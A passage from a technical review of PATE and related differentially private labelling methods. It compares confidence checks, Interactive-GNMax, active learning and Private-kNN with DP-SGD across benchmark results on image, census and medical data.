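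Labels that pass the check tend to use less of the privacy budget and to be more accurate. When the teachers agree strongly, the data-dependent privacy loss is lower, and their choice is more likely to be correct and to remain the top choice after noise is added. In some of the 2018 experiments, students trained on private labels almost always did better than students trained on the same number of non-private labels.

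With so much noise, though, the check is a rough filter. These are the chances of passing it at the MNIST settings, where the threshold was 200 of the 250 votes:

| Votes for the leading class | Chance of getting an answer |
|---|---|
| 240 | 61% |
| 170 | 42% |
| 110 | 27% |

Suppose a fifth of the 640 votes are split 110 to 90 and the rest are nearly unanimous. After the check, split votes, which produce the labels most likely to be wrong, make up a tenth of the answers instead of a fifth. At order 14, this reduces the Rényi privacy loss by about 0.30 compared with answering the same number of randomly chosen queries. The checks add 0.20, so the net reduction is about 0.10. Some wrong labels remain, and Zhang and colleagues designed PATE++ partly to deal with them.

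The 2018 paper recommends a threshold of 60% to 80% of the teachers, but most of its experiments used thresholds outside that range. For SVHN and census records, the threshold was 300 votes with only 250 teachers, so even a unanimous vote passed just 40% of the time. For one Glyph student, the threshold was 1,000 votes with 5,000 teachers, and the check rejected only about 1,200 of 12,000 queries.

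### Skipping what the student already knows

A label that passes the check can still waste privacy budget if the student would have predicted it anyway. Interactive-GNMax therefore compares the teachers' votes with the student's current predictions. For each class, it multiplies the student's predicted probability by the number of teachers and subtracts the product from the vote count. It then adds noise to the largest difference and compares the sum with the threshold.

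If the difference is large enough, the teachers label the example through GNMax. If it is too small, the student trains on its own prediction when the confidence of that prediction is high enough, and otherwise the example stays unlabelled. The student's predictions depend only on public data and labels already released, so the comparison uses no more of the privacy budget than the check in Confident-GNMax.

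Suppose 4,600 of 5,000 Glyph teachers say that an image shows a comma. The second round of the 2018 experiment used a threshold of 3,500 and σ₁ = 2,000, which gives these results:

| Student's prediction | Largest difference | Chance that the teachers label the image |
|---|---|---|
| Comma, 92% | About 0 | 4% |
| Unsure, comma 10% | 4,100 | 62% |
| Apostrophe, 92%; comma, 2% | 4,500 | 69% |

The check comes first so that a confident but wrong student is corrected. But at this noise level, the check would miss the apostrophe error 31% of the time, and the student would train on its own mistake.

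Interactive-GNMax needs a student that already makes useful predictions, so Papernot and colleagues trained the Glyph student in two rounds. In the first, Confident-GNMax answered about 3,400 of 6,000 queries at ε ≈ 0.59. In the second, the student sent 10,000 more queries to Interactive-GNMax. The best results came when the two rounds had about the same Rényi privacy loss. Epsilon grows roughly with the square root of that loss, so doubling the loss raised epsilon by a factor of about 1.4, to 0.837.

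### Results on four datasets

The 2018 experiments compared the new rules with LNMax. The epsilons below are calculated using teacher agreement and exclude the additional privacy loss from publishing these values safely.

| Dataset | Rule | Labels | ε | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LNMax | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | LNMax | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.1% | 99.2% |
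| MNIST | Confident-GNMax | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | LNMax | 500 | 5.04 | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | LNMax | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident-GNMax | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Census records | LNMax | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Census records | Confident-GNMax | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | LNMax | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident-GNMax | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
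| Glyph | Interactive-GNMax, two rounds | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

SVHN, where labels had been scarce, gained the most. At an epsilon of about 5, the student could get six times as many labels and was nine points more accurate. The Gaussian noise, its privacy analysis and the check all contributed to these gains, and the table does not show how much each contributed.

The Glyph students' accuracy stayed seven to nine points below that of the model trained without privacy. More labels would not have closed the gap, since a model trained on 200,000 queries reached only 77%. Papernot and colleagues suspect that mislabelled images and uneven class sizes caused it. Some symbols are at least five times as common as others, so covering the rare ones takes many queries.

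The paper's text and table report different figures for both of these students. The text reports 73.5% accuracy at ε = 1.02 for the Confident-GNMax student, while the table reports 75.5% at ε = 2.03. A calculation in an appendix gives ε = 2.07 for the table's settings, which supports the table's epsilon. For the two-round student, the text reports 10,422 answered queries and the table reports 4,341. The larger number may include the student's own predictions, reused as labels, but the paper does not explain the difference.

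### Charging mainly for unstable votes

Both of these rules use privacy budget on every check. The sparse vector technique, which Bassily and colleagues adapted to teacher votes, uses it mainly on queries that fail. It measures how many teachers would have to change their votes before one more change could alter the winner. With two classes, this distance is about half the vote gap. The owner adds Laplace noise to the distance and compares it with a noisy threshold. If the noisy distance is above the threshold, the query passes and the owner releases the winning label without adding noise to the votes. Otherwise, the query fails, and the owner releases nothing, draws new noise for the threshold and counts one failure. The process stops after T failures.

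The exact label is safe to release when no single record can change the winner, because the label is then the same with or without any one person's data. When a single record can change the winner, the distance is zero, and the threshold is so high that adding noise almost never raises the distance above it. The allowance δ covers the remaining chance.

The threshold therefore depends on the number of labels only through a logarithm, but on T through a square root. The table shows the vote gap each method needs with two classes at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, using Liu and colleagues' version of the rule. The GNMax column allows 1% of labels to flip.

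| Labels | GNMax | Sparse vector, T = 1 | Sparse vector, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 230 | 1,020 | 3,230 |
| 10,000 | 2,280 | 1,300 | 4,100 |

The technique needs a smaller gap than GNMax only when the student requests many labels and almost none of the votes are close. With 10,000 labels, it loses this advantage once T exceeds three. At ε = 0.1, every gap in the table is about ten times as large.

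Teachers in real ensembles disagree far more often than that. Papernot and colleagues found that the technique did not seem to reduce the privacy loss in their setting, where a constant fraction of queries gets an answer.

### Letting the student choose the examples

Choosing queries uses none of the privacy budget if the choice depends only on public examples and labels already released. Active learning does this by requesting labels where the student has most to learn. In the 2016 experiments, the simplest method was also the most effective. The student trained on some labels, ranked the remaining examples by its highest class probability, and requested labels for those it was least certain about. With the same number of queries, this raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points compared with choosing examples arbitrarily. These students learned only from labelled examples, and Papernot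 and colleagues got better results from semi-supervised training.

Liu and colleagues developed PATE with Active Student Queries (PATE-ASQ), a version with theoretical guarantees. In its theoretical form, the student keeps a set of all the classifiers that fit the released labels reasonably well. It requests a label only when two of them disagree about an example, and after each new label it discards classifiers that fit the labels too poorly. The experiments used a practical approximation that does not list the classifiers. The student could request labels for at most 30% of the public examples, which allows about 45% less noise at the same epsilon.

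| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, all examples labelled | Accuracy, PATE-ASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.5 | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 75.3% | 77.3% |
| Mushroom | 2 | 89.7% | 88.6% |
| Mushroom | No noise | 97.7% | 91.5% |
| real-sim | 0.5 | 63.6% | 73.9% |
| real-sim | 1 | 75.5% | 80.4% |
| real-sim | 2 | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| real-sim | No noise | 82.3% | 82.9% |

On real-sim, PATE-ASQ gained ten points of accuracy at ε = 0.5 and two at ε = 2. On mushroom, where the full set has only 163 examples, using fewer labels lowered accuracy by six points without noise, and that loss cancelled much of the benefit.

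Liu and colleagues compared PATE-ASQ only with labelling everything, not with labelling a random 30%, so it is unclear how much the choice of examples contributed. Requesting 434 labels instead of 1,447 raises n·ε/√L for real-sim at ε = 0.5 from 7.6 to 13.9. At similar values in the earlier comparison, noise lowered accuracy by about 7 to 8 points, and PATE-ASQ lost 9. Less noise alone could therefore account for most of the gain.

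Active learning can also work against the teacher checks. An example near the border between two classes is informative for the student, but the teachers are likely to disagree on it, so its label uses more of the privacy budget and is less reliable. Liu and colleagues do not establish how much the examples selected by active learning overlap with the unstable ones. Interactive-GNMax avoids the conflict by looking for examples that are hard for the student but easy for the teachers, though the check that finds them also uses some of the privacy budget.

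### When the check is too noisy to help

The privacy loss from checking becomes a serious problem as epsilon shrinks. In the two-round Glyph experiment, the 16,000 checks would have used an epsilon of 0.44 even with no answers. Papernot and colleagues estimate that checks used a third to a half of the budget in their interactive experiments.

Suppose 250 teachers vote on 200 examples. The leading class gets 240 votes on half of them, and 110 on the other half, where the runner-up gets 90. The owner sets the threshold at 175 votes and divides the budget equally between checks and answers, with worst-case accounting and δ = 10⁻⁵. About 100 examples get an answer at every epsilon. The last column shows the result if the owner skips the checks and uses the whole budget on 100 randomly chosen examples. Both columns of correct labels assume the leading class is right.

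| ε | σ₁ and σ₂ | Clear votes that pass | Split votes that pass | Correct labels, with checks | Correct labels, without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 90% | 10% | 95 | 82 |
| 1 | 98 | 75% | 25% | 67 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 194 | 63% | 37% | 33 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 962 | 53% | 47% | 13 | 14 |

At ε = 2, the check removes most of the split votes and yields 13 more correct labels. At ε = 1, it no longer helps, because it uses part of the privacy budget and so raises the noise on every answer by 41%. At ε = 0.1, it is little better than chance. The teachers' leading class would probably often be wrong on split votes, which would make the check somewhat more useful.

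Adding teachers lowers the break-even point. With 5,000 teachers voting in the same proportions, the check would break even near ε = 0.05. That helps explain why checking worked on Glyph at an epsilon below 1, even though the student needed thousands of queries.

Raising the threshold makes a noisy check more selective, but then few examples pass. Papernot and colleagues compared two thresholds on 25,000 Glyph queries, with σ₁ = 1,500. At 3,500 votes, the check kept most examples with strong agreement but let through many on which only 50% to 70% of the teachers agreed. At 5,000 votes, the size of the whole ensemble, it removed nearly all the contested examples but also many clear ones. An example with 4,500 votes has a 75% chance of passing the lower threshold and a 37% chance of passing the higher one.

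At small epsilon, this becomes very wasteful. In the example with 250 teachers at ε = 0.5, the owner would need a threshold of about 770 votes to favor clear examples as strongly as at ε = 2. Only about one clear example in 300 would then get a label. The few labels would be mostly for the easiest examples, which teach the student little about the borders between classes. Groups of people whose records the teachers disagree on would be largely missing from the student's labelled data.

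## What experiments measured at small epsilon

By the calculations so far, an owner with 100 teachers cannot supply useful labels at ε = 1. In the widest experimental test, *DPMLBench*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained private image classifiers with twelve methods, including PATE, at ten values of ε: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 100 and 1,000. PATE's accuracy collapsed at small ε, as expected. On the harder datasets, it was also poor at ε = 100 and above, where there is very little noise.

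### How the benchmark worked

The benchmark covers MNIST, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of ten kinds of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Wei and colleagues used four networks: a small convolutional network with 170,000 parameters, a ResNet with 260,000, an InceptionNet with 2 million and a VGG network with 129 million. They set δ to 10⁻⁵ throughout.

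PATE used 100 teachers, and its public examples were 90% of the images originally reserved for testing (9,000 for MNIST). Wei and colleagues calculated the noise in advance from the budget and a fixed number of queries. They therefore could not use the check that leaves contested examples unlabelled, because it makes the number of answers vary.

The main comparison is with DP-SGD, which trains a single model on all the private records. Ordinary training takes a small batch of examples, calculates for each one the change in the parameters that would most reduce its error (the gradient), and moves the parameters by the average. DP-SGD adds two steps. First, it shortens any gradient g that is longer than a limit C:

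clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to norm at most C, so no single record can move the parameters far. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the summed gradients. Its privacy loss accumulates over training steps, whereas PATE's accumulates over labels. A larger network has more coordinates and so receives more noise in total, while the noise in PATE's votes does not depend on network size.

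Wei and colleagues define "utility loss" as the share of the non-private model's accuracy that a private model loses. For the small network on MNIST, they report losses of 72% for PATE and 22% for DP-SGD at ε = 1, and of 33% and 7.5% at ε = 4. These figures appear to be plain error rates instead. For one variant of DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, the paper gives an accuracy of 51.1% in one table and a loss of 48.7% in another, which add up to almost 100%. Under the paper's definition, the loss would be about 26%. The two measures barely differ on MNIST, where the non-private model is nearly perfect. The accuracies below are therefore 100% minus the published loss.

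### PATE and DP-SGD at ε = 4 and below

These are the results for the small network:

| Dataset | No privacy | PATE, ε = 1 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | PATE, ε = 4 | DP-SGD, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 28.2% | 78.0% | 66.6% | 92.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.0% | 14.7% | 68.7% | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| SVHN | 87.7% | 10.5% | 28.4% | 17.9% | 76.8% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. On SVHN, always answering "1", the most common digit, gives about 20%, so PATE learned nothing useful there at either budget.

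The noise formulas explain the results at ε = 1. Even if the student requests only 100 labels, σ has to be 69 votes, and a unanimous vote of 100 teachers produces the right label only about half the time. At ε = 0.2, σ is 341 votes and that chance drops to about 15%. The ResNet student's accuracy at that budget was 9% on MNIST and 11% on Fashion-MNIST, no better than guessing.

DP-SGD also performed poorly at ε = 0.2 on the harder tasks. With the ResNet, it reached 64% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST but only 17% on SVHN. Accuracy depended heavily on the network, as the small network with DP-SGD averaged only 22% on Fashion-MNIST at the same budget.

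PATE's accuracy also varied widely between runs. At ε = 4 on MNIST, its standard deviation was 12 points for the small network and 16 for the ResNet, while DP-SGD's was below one point for both.

The same ε is a somewhat stronger guarantee for PATE than for DP-SGD. The benchmark defines neighbouring datasets as ones that differ by adding or removing one record. Replacing a record takes one removal and one addition, which can roughly double ε for DP-SGD. Replacement does not raise PATE's ε, because replacing a record within one teacher's slice of the data still affects only that teacher. This difference cannot explain PATE's lower accuracy, since PATE at ε = 4 was less accurate on all three datasets than DP-SGD at ε = 1.

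### What still fails without the noise

These ResNet results at ε = 100 show how well each method works when noise is a minor problem, although an ε that large gives no meaningful privacy. Private-kNN is a variant of PATE that takes votes from private records similar to the public example, so it doesn't need to split the data.

| Dataset | No privacy | DP-SGD | PATE | Private-kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
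| MNIST | 99.1% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 90.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.2% | 84.2% | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| SVHN | 92.9% | 88.5% | 26.8% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 61.5% | 18.0% | 25.0% |

On CIFAR-10, PATE was not far above guessing. Noise cannot be the main reason, because even if the student had requested labels for all 9,000 public images, the noise's σ would have been about 13 votes at ε = 100 and 3 votes at ε = 1,000. Raising ε from 100 to 1,000 changed the ResNet student's accuracy on the other three datasets by about three points at most, and accuracy fell on two of them. With the VGG network, PATE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10% even at ε = 1,000.

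A likely cause is that the teachers had too little data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 teachers could have had at most 500 each. Wei and colleagues set aside part of the training set for the models they used in privacy attacks. If they set aside half, each teacher had 250 images, or 25 per class.

Comparing PATE with Private-kNN, which does not split the data, helps to separate the effect of splitting from that of poor student training. On SVHN, Private-kNN was more than twice as accurate as PATE, which suggests that splitting caused most of PATE's loss of accuracy. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the two methods were about equally accurate, so splitting was probably not the main problem. Both methods train a student on public images, and Wei and colleagues suspect that this semi-supervised training adds randomness and needs careful tuning.

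They explicitly blame small slices only for the VGG network's results, because the network is too large to learn from so few images. PATE's MNIST accuracy with this network at ε = 100 averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of 40 points. Two good runs and one that learned nothing would produce similar figures. DP-SGD with the same network reached only 9% on MNIST at ε = 4, because of noise on millions of parameters, but 87% at ε = 100. A larger budget reduces that noise but does not give PATE's teachers more data.

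### Why the original papers reported much better results

The 2016 MNIST student of Papernot and colleagues reached 98% accuracy at ε = 2.04, while the benchmark's students stayed below 70% at ε = 4. Several differences between the experiments contributed to this gap.

The 2016 epsilon takes into account how strongly the teachers agreed, whereas Wei and colleagues had to fix the noise before seeing any votes, so their budgets are worst-case ones. The worst-case epsilon for the same 2016 labels was 5.8, or 3.6 with tighter accounting. The 2016 result is therefore best compared with the benchmark's results at ε = 4, where the gap is still about 30 points.

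The benchmark also had fewer teachers, 100 instead of 250, so the same percentage lead was only 40% as many votes. Its students probably also requested many more than 100 labels. With 100 labels at ε = 4, σ would be only 18 votes, and most clear votes would survive. But the ResNet's accuracy on MNIST rose from 69% at ε = 4 to 93% at ε = 100, so noise must still have lowered accuracy substantially at ε = 4.

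On SVHN, the 2016 teachers had about 2,400 images each. The benchmark used only the standard training set of 73,257 images, which gives 100 teachers fewer than 733 each. On MNIST, the benchmark's teachers probably each had at least 240 images, the number each teacher had in 2016.

The students differed too. The 2016 MNIST student was more accurate than its labels because it also learned from unlabelled images. The benchmark's ResNet student had the same number of public images but reached only 90% to 93% accuracy, even with very little noise. That roughly matches the accuracy of the 2016 teachers' noisy vote, so the unlabelled images don't seem to have helped it much.

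Tuning may also have favoured DP-SGD, because where a method's original paper did not specify a setting, Wei and colleagues used the one that worked best for DP-SGD. The benchmark tested PATE with a modest ensemble and little tuning, as is realistic for many owners, so its results are not an upper limit on PATE's accuracy.

### Which classes lose accuracy first

A model can have high average accuracy even if it misclassifies every example of a rare class. In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) trained models with both methods on a version of MNIST with 500 training images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of every other digit. They reduced the 8s in the test set in the same proportion, to 100 of 9,100 images. A model that misread every 8 would lose only 1.1 percentage points of overall accuracy.

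Uniyal and colleagues used 50 teachers for PATE and repeated each experiment five times, at ε = 0.5, 5 and 15. PATE's accuracy on 8s was roughly twice that of DP-SGD at the same ε, and it varied less between runs. They suggest that the noise in every DP-SGD update overwhelms the weak signal from a rare class, while PATE's teachers train without noise. They also suggest that teachers trained on different slices of the data make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in the vote.

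PATE's accuracy on 8s was about the same at ε = 0.5 as at ε = 15, which is hard to reconcile with the privacy accounting used so far. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, worst-case accounting allows only one or two labels if a unanimous vote of 50 teachers is to be right nine times in ten. Taking the teachers' agreement into account does not help enough, because even unanimous votes from 50 teachers cannot bring the total ε much below 0.9. The flat results would be easier to explain if ε were the privacy loss of a single label, so they are weak evidence that PATE protects rare classes at a small total ε.

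Uniyal and colleagues used about 5,000 SVHN images of each digit except 8, which had 2,500. PATE and DP-SGD both had less than 5% accuracy on 8s at ε = 5 and ε = 8. PATE's results were more consistent, but neither method was usable for that digit.

They also varied the number of teachers, testing 1, 10, 50, 100 and 250. Ten gave the best results. A single teacher did worse, since its one vote is easily lost in the noise. At 50 teachers, overall accuracy was lower and the 8s had fallen further behind the other digits. Accuracy on 8s was close to zero with 250 teachers on MNIST and with 100 on SVHN. The number of examples in each MNIST slice explains why:

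| Teachers | Images per teacher | Images of 8 per teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,550 | 50 |
| 50 | 910 | 10 |
| 250 | 182 | 2 |

A teacher trained on 182 digits, only two of them 8s, will rarely predict "8", so the ensemble agrees on a wrong label. The best number of teachers for the rare class is therefore much lower than the roughly 400 needed on balanced MNIST to withstand the noise on 100 labels at ε = 1.

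### Who bears the cost of the noise

Noise also affects some people more than others when every group has enough data. Tran and colleagues measure this by excess risk, which for a group of people is

R(group) = E[loss of the student trained on noisy votes] − loss of the student trained on the same votes without noise.

A student is unfair in this sense if one group's excess risk is much higher than another's.

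Their bound, described earlier, limits how far noise moves the student's parameters from θ* to θ. A given shift in the parameters then affects people differently. In logistic regression, the prediction for a person with features x depends on whether the score θ·x is positive or negative. The shift changes that score by at most

|θ·x − θ*·x| ≤ ‖θ − θ*‖ · ‖x‖.

Scores can change more for people with large feature values, and a small change is enough to reverse the prediction for people near the decision boundary. Tran and colleagues identify input size and distance from the boundary as the main properties of the data that make the harm uneven.

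The experiments tested the theory on census, credit-card, bank and Parkinson's disease records, using small neural networks and averaging results over 100 repetitions. On the credit-card records, with 150 teachers and noise of σ = 50, a stronger penalty on large parameters reduced the difference in excess risk between two groups but made the student less accurate. On income data with the same noise, adding teachers reduced the difference between groups and raised accuracy, although accuracy could fall again with very large ensembles.

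This seems to contradict Uniyal and colleagues, who found that adding teachers beyond ten harmed the rare class, but the two studies measure different harms. Excess risk measures only the damage from noise, because the students trained with and without noise learn from the same teachers. If the teachers never recognise an 8, both students fail on 8s, and the excess risk for that class is close to zero. To find out whether a group is worse off, an owner has to compare the student with a model trained on all the data.

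### How DP-SGD has improved since

DP-SGD has improved much since these comparisons, although not all the reported gains are reliable. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) repeated experiments from 11 recent papers that each claimed record accuracy for a variant of DP-SGD. Their results were consistent with all 11 papers, but only seven of the techniques fully delivered the claimed improvement when the dataset or network changed. The papers behind the other four often used too few test tasks, reported a single run, or did not test each part of the method separately.

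To measure how much accuracy depends on the random seed, Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same models 500 times with different seeds. On MNIST, DP-SGD averaged 96.8% accuracy at ε = 1 and 98.3% at ε = 4, compared with 99.2% without privacy. The small network in Wei and colleagues' benchmark reached only 78% and 92.5% at those budgets, so that benchmark also understates what DP-SGD can do. Accuracy varied little between runs on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points at ε = 1. On CIFAR-10 at the same budget, the best and worst of the 500 runs were 5.5 points apart.

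Chance differences of this size make it easy to report improvements that do not exist. Bao and Bindschaedler simulated a researcher who runs one method ten times, keeps the best three results and compares them with three random runs of the same method. At ε = 1, a common rule of thumb, which requires the gap to exceed the two standard deviations combined, produced false positives in about 40% of trials. A paired t-test, which compares matched runs, produced them in 19%.

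Bao and Bindschaedler did not test PATE, but variation between runs is a worse problem for the PATE students in the 2023 benchmark than in their experiments. By their rule for planning experiments, detecting a five-point improvement when runs vary by 12 points would take nearly 100 pairs of runs.

Some of the gains in DP-SGD also shrink as ε falls. One of the most successful techniques makes several altered copies of each training image and averages their gradients before clipping, so the extra copies have no privacy cost. Bao and Bindschaedler measured its effect on CIFAR-10 with no pretraining:

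| ε | Ordinary DP-SGD | With altered copies | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32.2% | 32.4% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 49.0% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 52.8% | 56.1% | 3.3 |
| 8 | 71.7% | 77.8% | 6.1 |

At ε = 0.1, the gain is smaller than the variation between runs. DP-SGD still learns something at this budget, since its 32% accuracy is well above the 10% from guessing, but the model is not useful. Reordering the network's normalisation and activation layers had a clearer effect, with a difference of about seven points between the best and worst orders.

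Pretraining on public data helps far more. Bao and Bindschaedler used DP-SGD to fine-tune a large image model on CIFAR-10 after it had been pretrained on public images. Its accuracy averaged 96.2% at ε = 0.5 and 97.8% at ε = 1, compared with 98.3% without privacy. The public data does not have to resemble the private data closely. A model pretrained on artificial images generated by random processes, then trained privately on CIFAR-10, reached 72.5% at ε = 1.

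PATE needs public data, and an owner who has such data can also use it to improve DP-SGD, so DP-SGD trained from scratch is no longer the right baseline. However, Bao and Bindschaedler warn that the assumption that data is public becomes more doubtful the more closely the data resembles the private data, and PATE usually needs a close match.

PATE's best older result on MNIST still compares well with DP-SGD. The 2018 student reached 98.5% accuracy at ε = 1.97, or about 2.5 when the privacy loss from publishing the ε value itself is included. DP-SGD in the 500-run experiment had slightly lower accuracy at ε = 4. But the PATE result depends on strong agreement among the teachers, which helps much less at budgets below 1.

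### Results on medical data

Medical records are a more realistic test than digits. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. It describes PATE, but none of the results it lists by privacy budget is labeled PATE, and DP-SGD is the most common method. The table shows how much private training reduced accuracy in some of these studies. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 50% is no better than guessing.

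| Data | Measure | No privacy | Smaller ε | Larger ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT scans | AUC | 99.7% | 92.0% (ε = 0.5) | 99.3% (ε = 8) |
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 89.7% | 84.0% (ε = 0.5) | 87.4% (ε = 7.9) |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Accuracy | 99.1% | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) | 95.3% (ε = 7.5) |
| MRI scans | Accuracy | 90.1% | 81.6% (ε = 1) | 90.0% (ε = 10) |
| Tabular records | AUC | 98% | 70% (ε = 1) | 92% (ε = 10) |
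| Skin images | Accuracy | 69.1% | 43% (ε = 3) | 61.2% (ε = 10) |

Near ε = 1, the accuracy loss ranges from about 6 points on chest X-rays to 28 on tabular records. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the larger losses on skin images and speech mainly to small datasets and more varied inputs. They describe the privacy at budgets between about 5 and 10 as "strong", although an ε of 8 guarantees very little privacy.

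Pretraining was often essential here too. In one chest X-ray study, models trained from scratch with DP-SGD learned nothing useful, while a small pretrained network stayed close to its non-private accuracy. In another, which tested models on X-rays from other hospitals, AUC was almost the same at ε = 1 as without privacy. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the noise may have kept the models from fitting features specific to one hospital's images.

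Only five of the reviewed studies examined how private training affected different groups of patients, and few of them did so at more than one ε. In the study of disordered speech, accuracy fell more for some age groups than for others. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that PATE does well when an ensemble of teachers can offset class imbalance. The MNIST experiment with few 8s supports this for ten teachers but not for 250.

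## Changes to the teachers that ease the tradeoff

A small epsilon requires many votes, but in PATE every extra teacher leaves the others with less data. Several later methods get more votes from the same private records, or let some records count for more than others, but each has a requirement that ordinary PATE does not.

### Private-kNN: records that vote directly

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Private-kNN*, removed the trained teachers altogether. The private records themselves vote, each for its own label. To label a public example, the owner does the following:

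1. Draw a random subset of the private records, including each one with probability γ. (This γ is a sampling rate, unrelated to the Laplace noise.)
2. Find the k records in the subset that are most similar to the public example, and count their labels.
3. Add noise to the leading count, and drop the example if the result is below about 60% of k.
4. Otherwise, draw a fresh subset, add Gaussian noise to every count and announce the winner.

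The student then trains on labelled and unlabelled public examples, as in PATE.

If one of the k nearest records is removed, the next nearest takes its place. This moves at most one vote from one class to another, so the noise has to mask a change no larger than in PATE. But the data doesn't have to be split, so k can be large without making any voter less accurate for lack of training data.

Sampling lowers the privacy loss because a given record is usually absent. With γ = 0.15, a record cannot affect 85% of the votes, and an attacker does not know which ones. For the noise levels used here, sampling multiplies the Rényi privacy loss of each answer by about γ², so the total epsilon shrinks roughly in proportion to γ. PATE cannot resample its records without retraining the teachers for every query.

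Sampling also greatly reduces the privacy budget used by the confidence check. Zhu and colleagues calculated that 8,192 checks with σ₁ = 85 use an epsilon of 5.67 under PATE's accounting. Drawing a quarter of the records for each check lowers this to 1.31. A tighter analysis, which relies on each check revealing only whether the example passed, lowers it to 1.04.

A drawback of using a small sample is that the nearest records in it are further from the query. The 300 nearest images in a 15% sample of MNIST cover about the same region as the 2,000 nearest in the whole dataset. At a given epsilon, sampling allows the noise to be multiplied by the sampling rate γ, so k sampled neighbours withstand it about as well as k/γ PATE teachers would. The settings that Zhu and colleagues used therefore match the noise tolerance of about 2,000 teachers on MNIST, the same number as in the distance comparison,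 and 27,000 on SVHN. Splitting the training data among that many teachers would have left each with fewer than 31 images.

The method can run out of data when ε is small. For 100 labels at ε = 0.1, the ensemble-size formula requires about 4,800 voters with a 60% gap, so about 3,100 of them must have the right label. MNIST has only about 6,000 images of each digit, so about half of them would have to be closer to the public example than nearly all images of other digits. This happens much sooner for rare classes. A 15% sample of Uniyal and colleagues' dataset, which has 500 images of the digit 8, contains about 75 of them. Even with perfect features, only a quarter of the 300 votes on an 8 would be for the right label, and about one in twelve 8s would pass the check.

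### Why Private-kNN depends on its features

The method measures similarity between features, which are numbers computed from each image. The procedure for computing them must not leak private data. Zhu and colleagues started with histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed description of the edge directions in an image. With these features, the noisy vote was 92.1% accurate on MNIST and 82.5% on SVHN.

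They then trained a student on those labels and used its network to compute better features for a second round. This adds no privacy loss, because the student is already private. On SVHN, label accuracy rose to 94.4% in the second round, and student accuracy rose from 86.6% to 91.6%.

The table shows their results beside PATE's. The face dataset, CelebA, has 40 attributes for each image, and the pedestrian dataset, Market1501, has 30.

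| Dataset | Private-kNN | PATE | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% at ε = 0.47 | 98.5% at ε = 1.97 | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 91.6% at ε = 0.49 | 91.6% at ε = 4.96 | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.8% at ε = 2.92 | Under 50%, even above ε = 10 | 80.5% |
| CelebA | 85.2% at ε = 1.24 | 85.0% at ε = 7.72 | 89.5% |
| Market1501 | 88.8% at ε = 0.67 | 85.6% at ε = 1.41 | 92.1% |

The Private-kNN epsilons are worst-case, while PATE's epsilons for MNIST and SVHN depend on agreement among the teachers. The 2018 MNIST student's worst-case epsilon is about 3.2.

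The settings listed for Private-kNN do not reproduce its epsilons. With γ = 0.15, σ₂ = 25 and 735 answers, the approximation above gives about 1.2 for MNIST instead of 0.47. For SVHN it gives about 0.2 instead of 0.49. Some of the listed settings are probably wrong. Even at an epsilon of 1.2, Private-kNN would still have a clear advantage on MNIST.

The comparison on Market1501 is not entirely fair because the two guarantees protect different amounts of data. Zhu and colleagues split PATE's data by person, so each teacher had about 40 images of two people, and PATE's guarantee covered all of a person's data. Private-kNN's guarantee covers one image. Someone with 20 images in the data could supply up to 20 of the neighbours in a vote, and their protection would then be much weaker than ε = 0.67. Private-kNN's stated ε therefore applies to a whole person only if each person contributes one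 record, or if the data owner accounts for people who contribute several.

### Private-kNN in an independent test

Wei and colleagues included Private-kNN in their benchmark, with γ = 0.15, two rounds and no confidence check. These are the accuracies with the ResNet, again taking the published losses as error rates:

| Dataset | PATE, ε = 0.2 | Private-kNN, ε = 0.2 | PATE, ε = 4 | Private-kNN, ε = 4 |
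|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.1% | 75.0% | 69.3% | 91.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.3% | 42.4% | 36.6% | 55.3% |
| SVHN | 9.9% | 18.7% | 14.1% | 59.1% |

At ε = 0.2, Private-kNN's accuracy on MNIST fell by about 25%. With the very large VGG network, it reached 82% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1, compared with 11% for DP-SGD. But with the ResNet at ε = 4, DP-SGD was more accurate on all three datasets, by 3 points on MNIST and more than 20 points on the other two.

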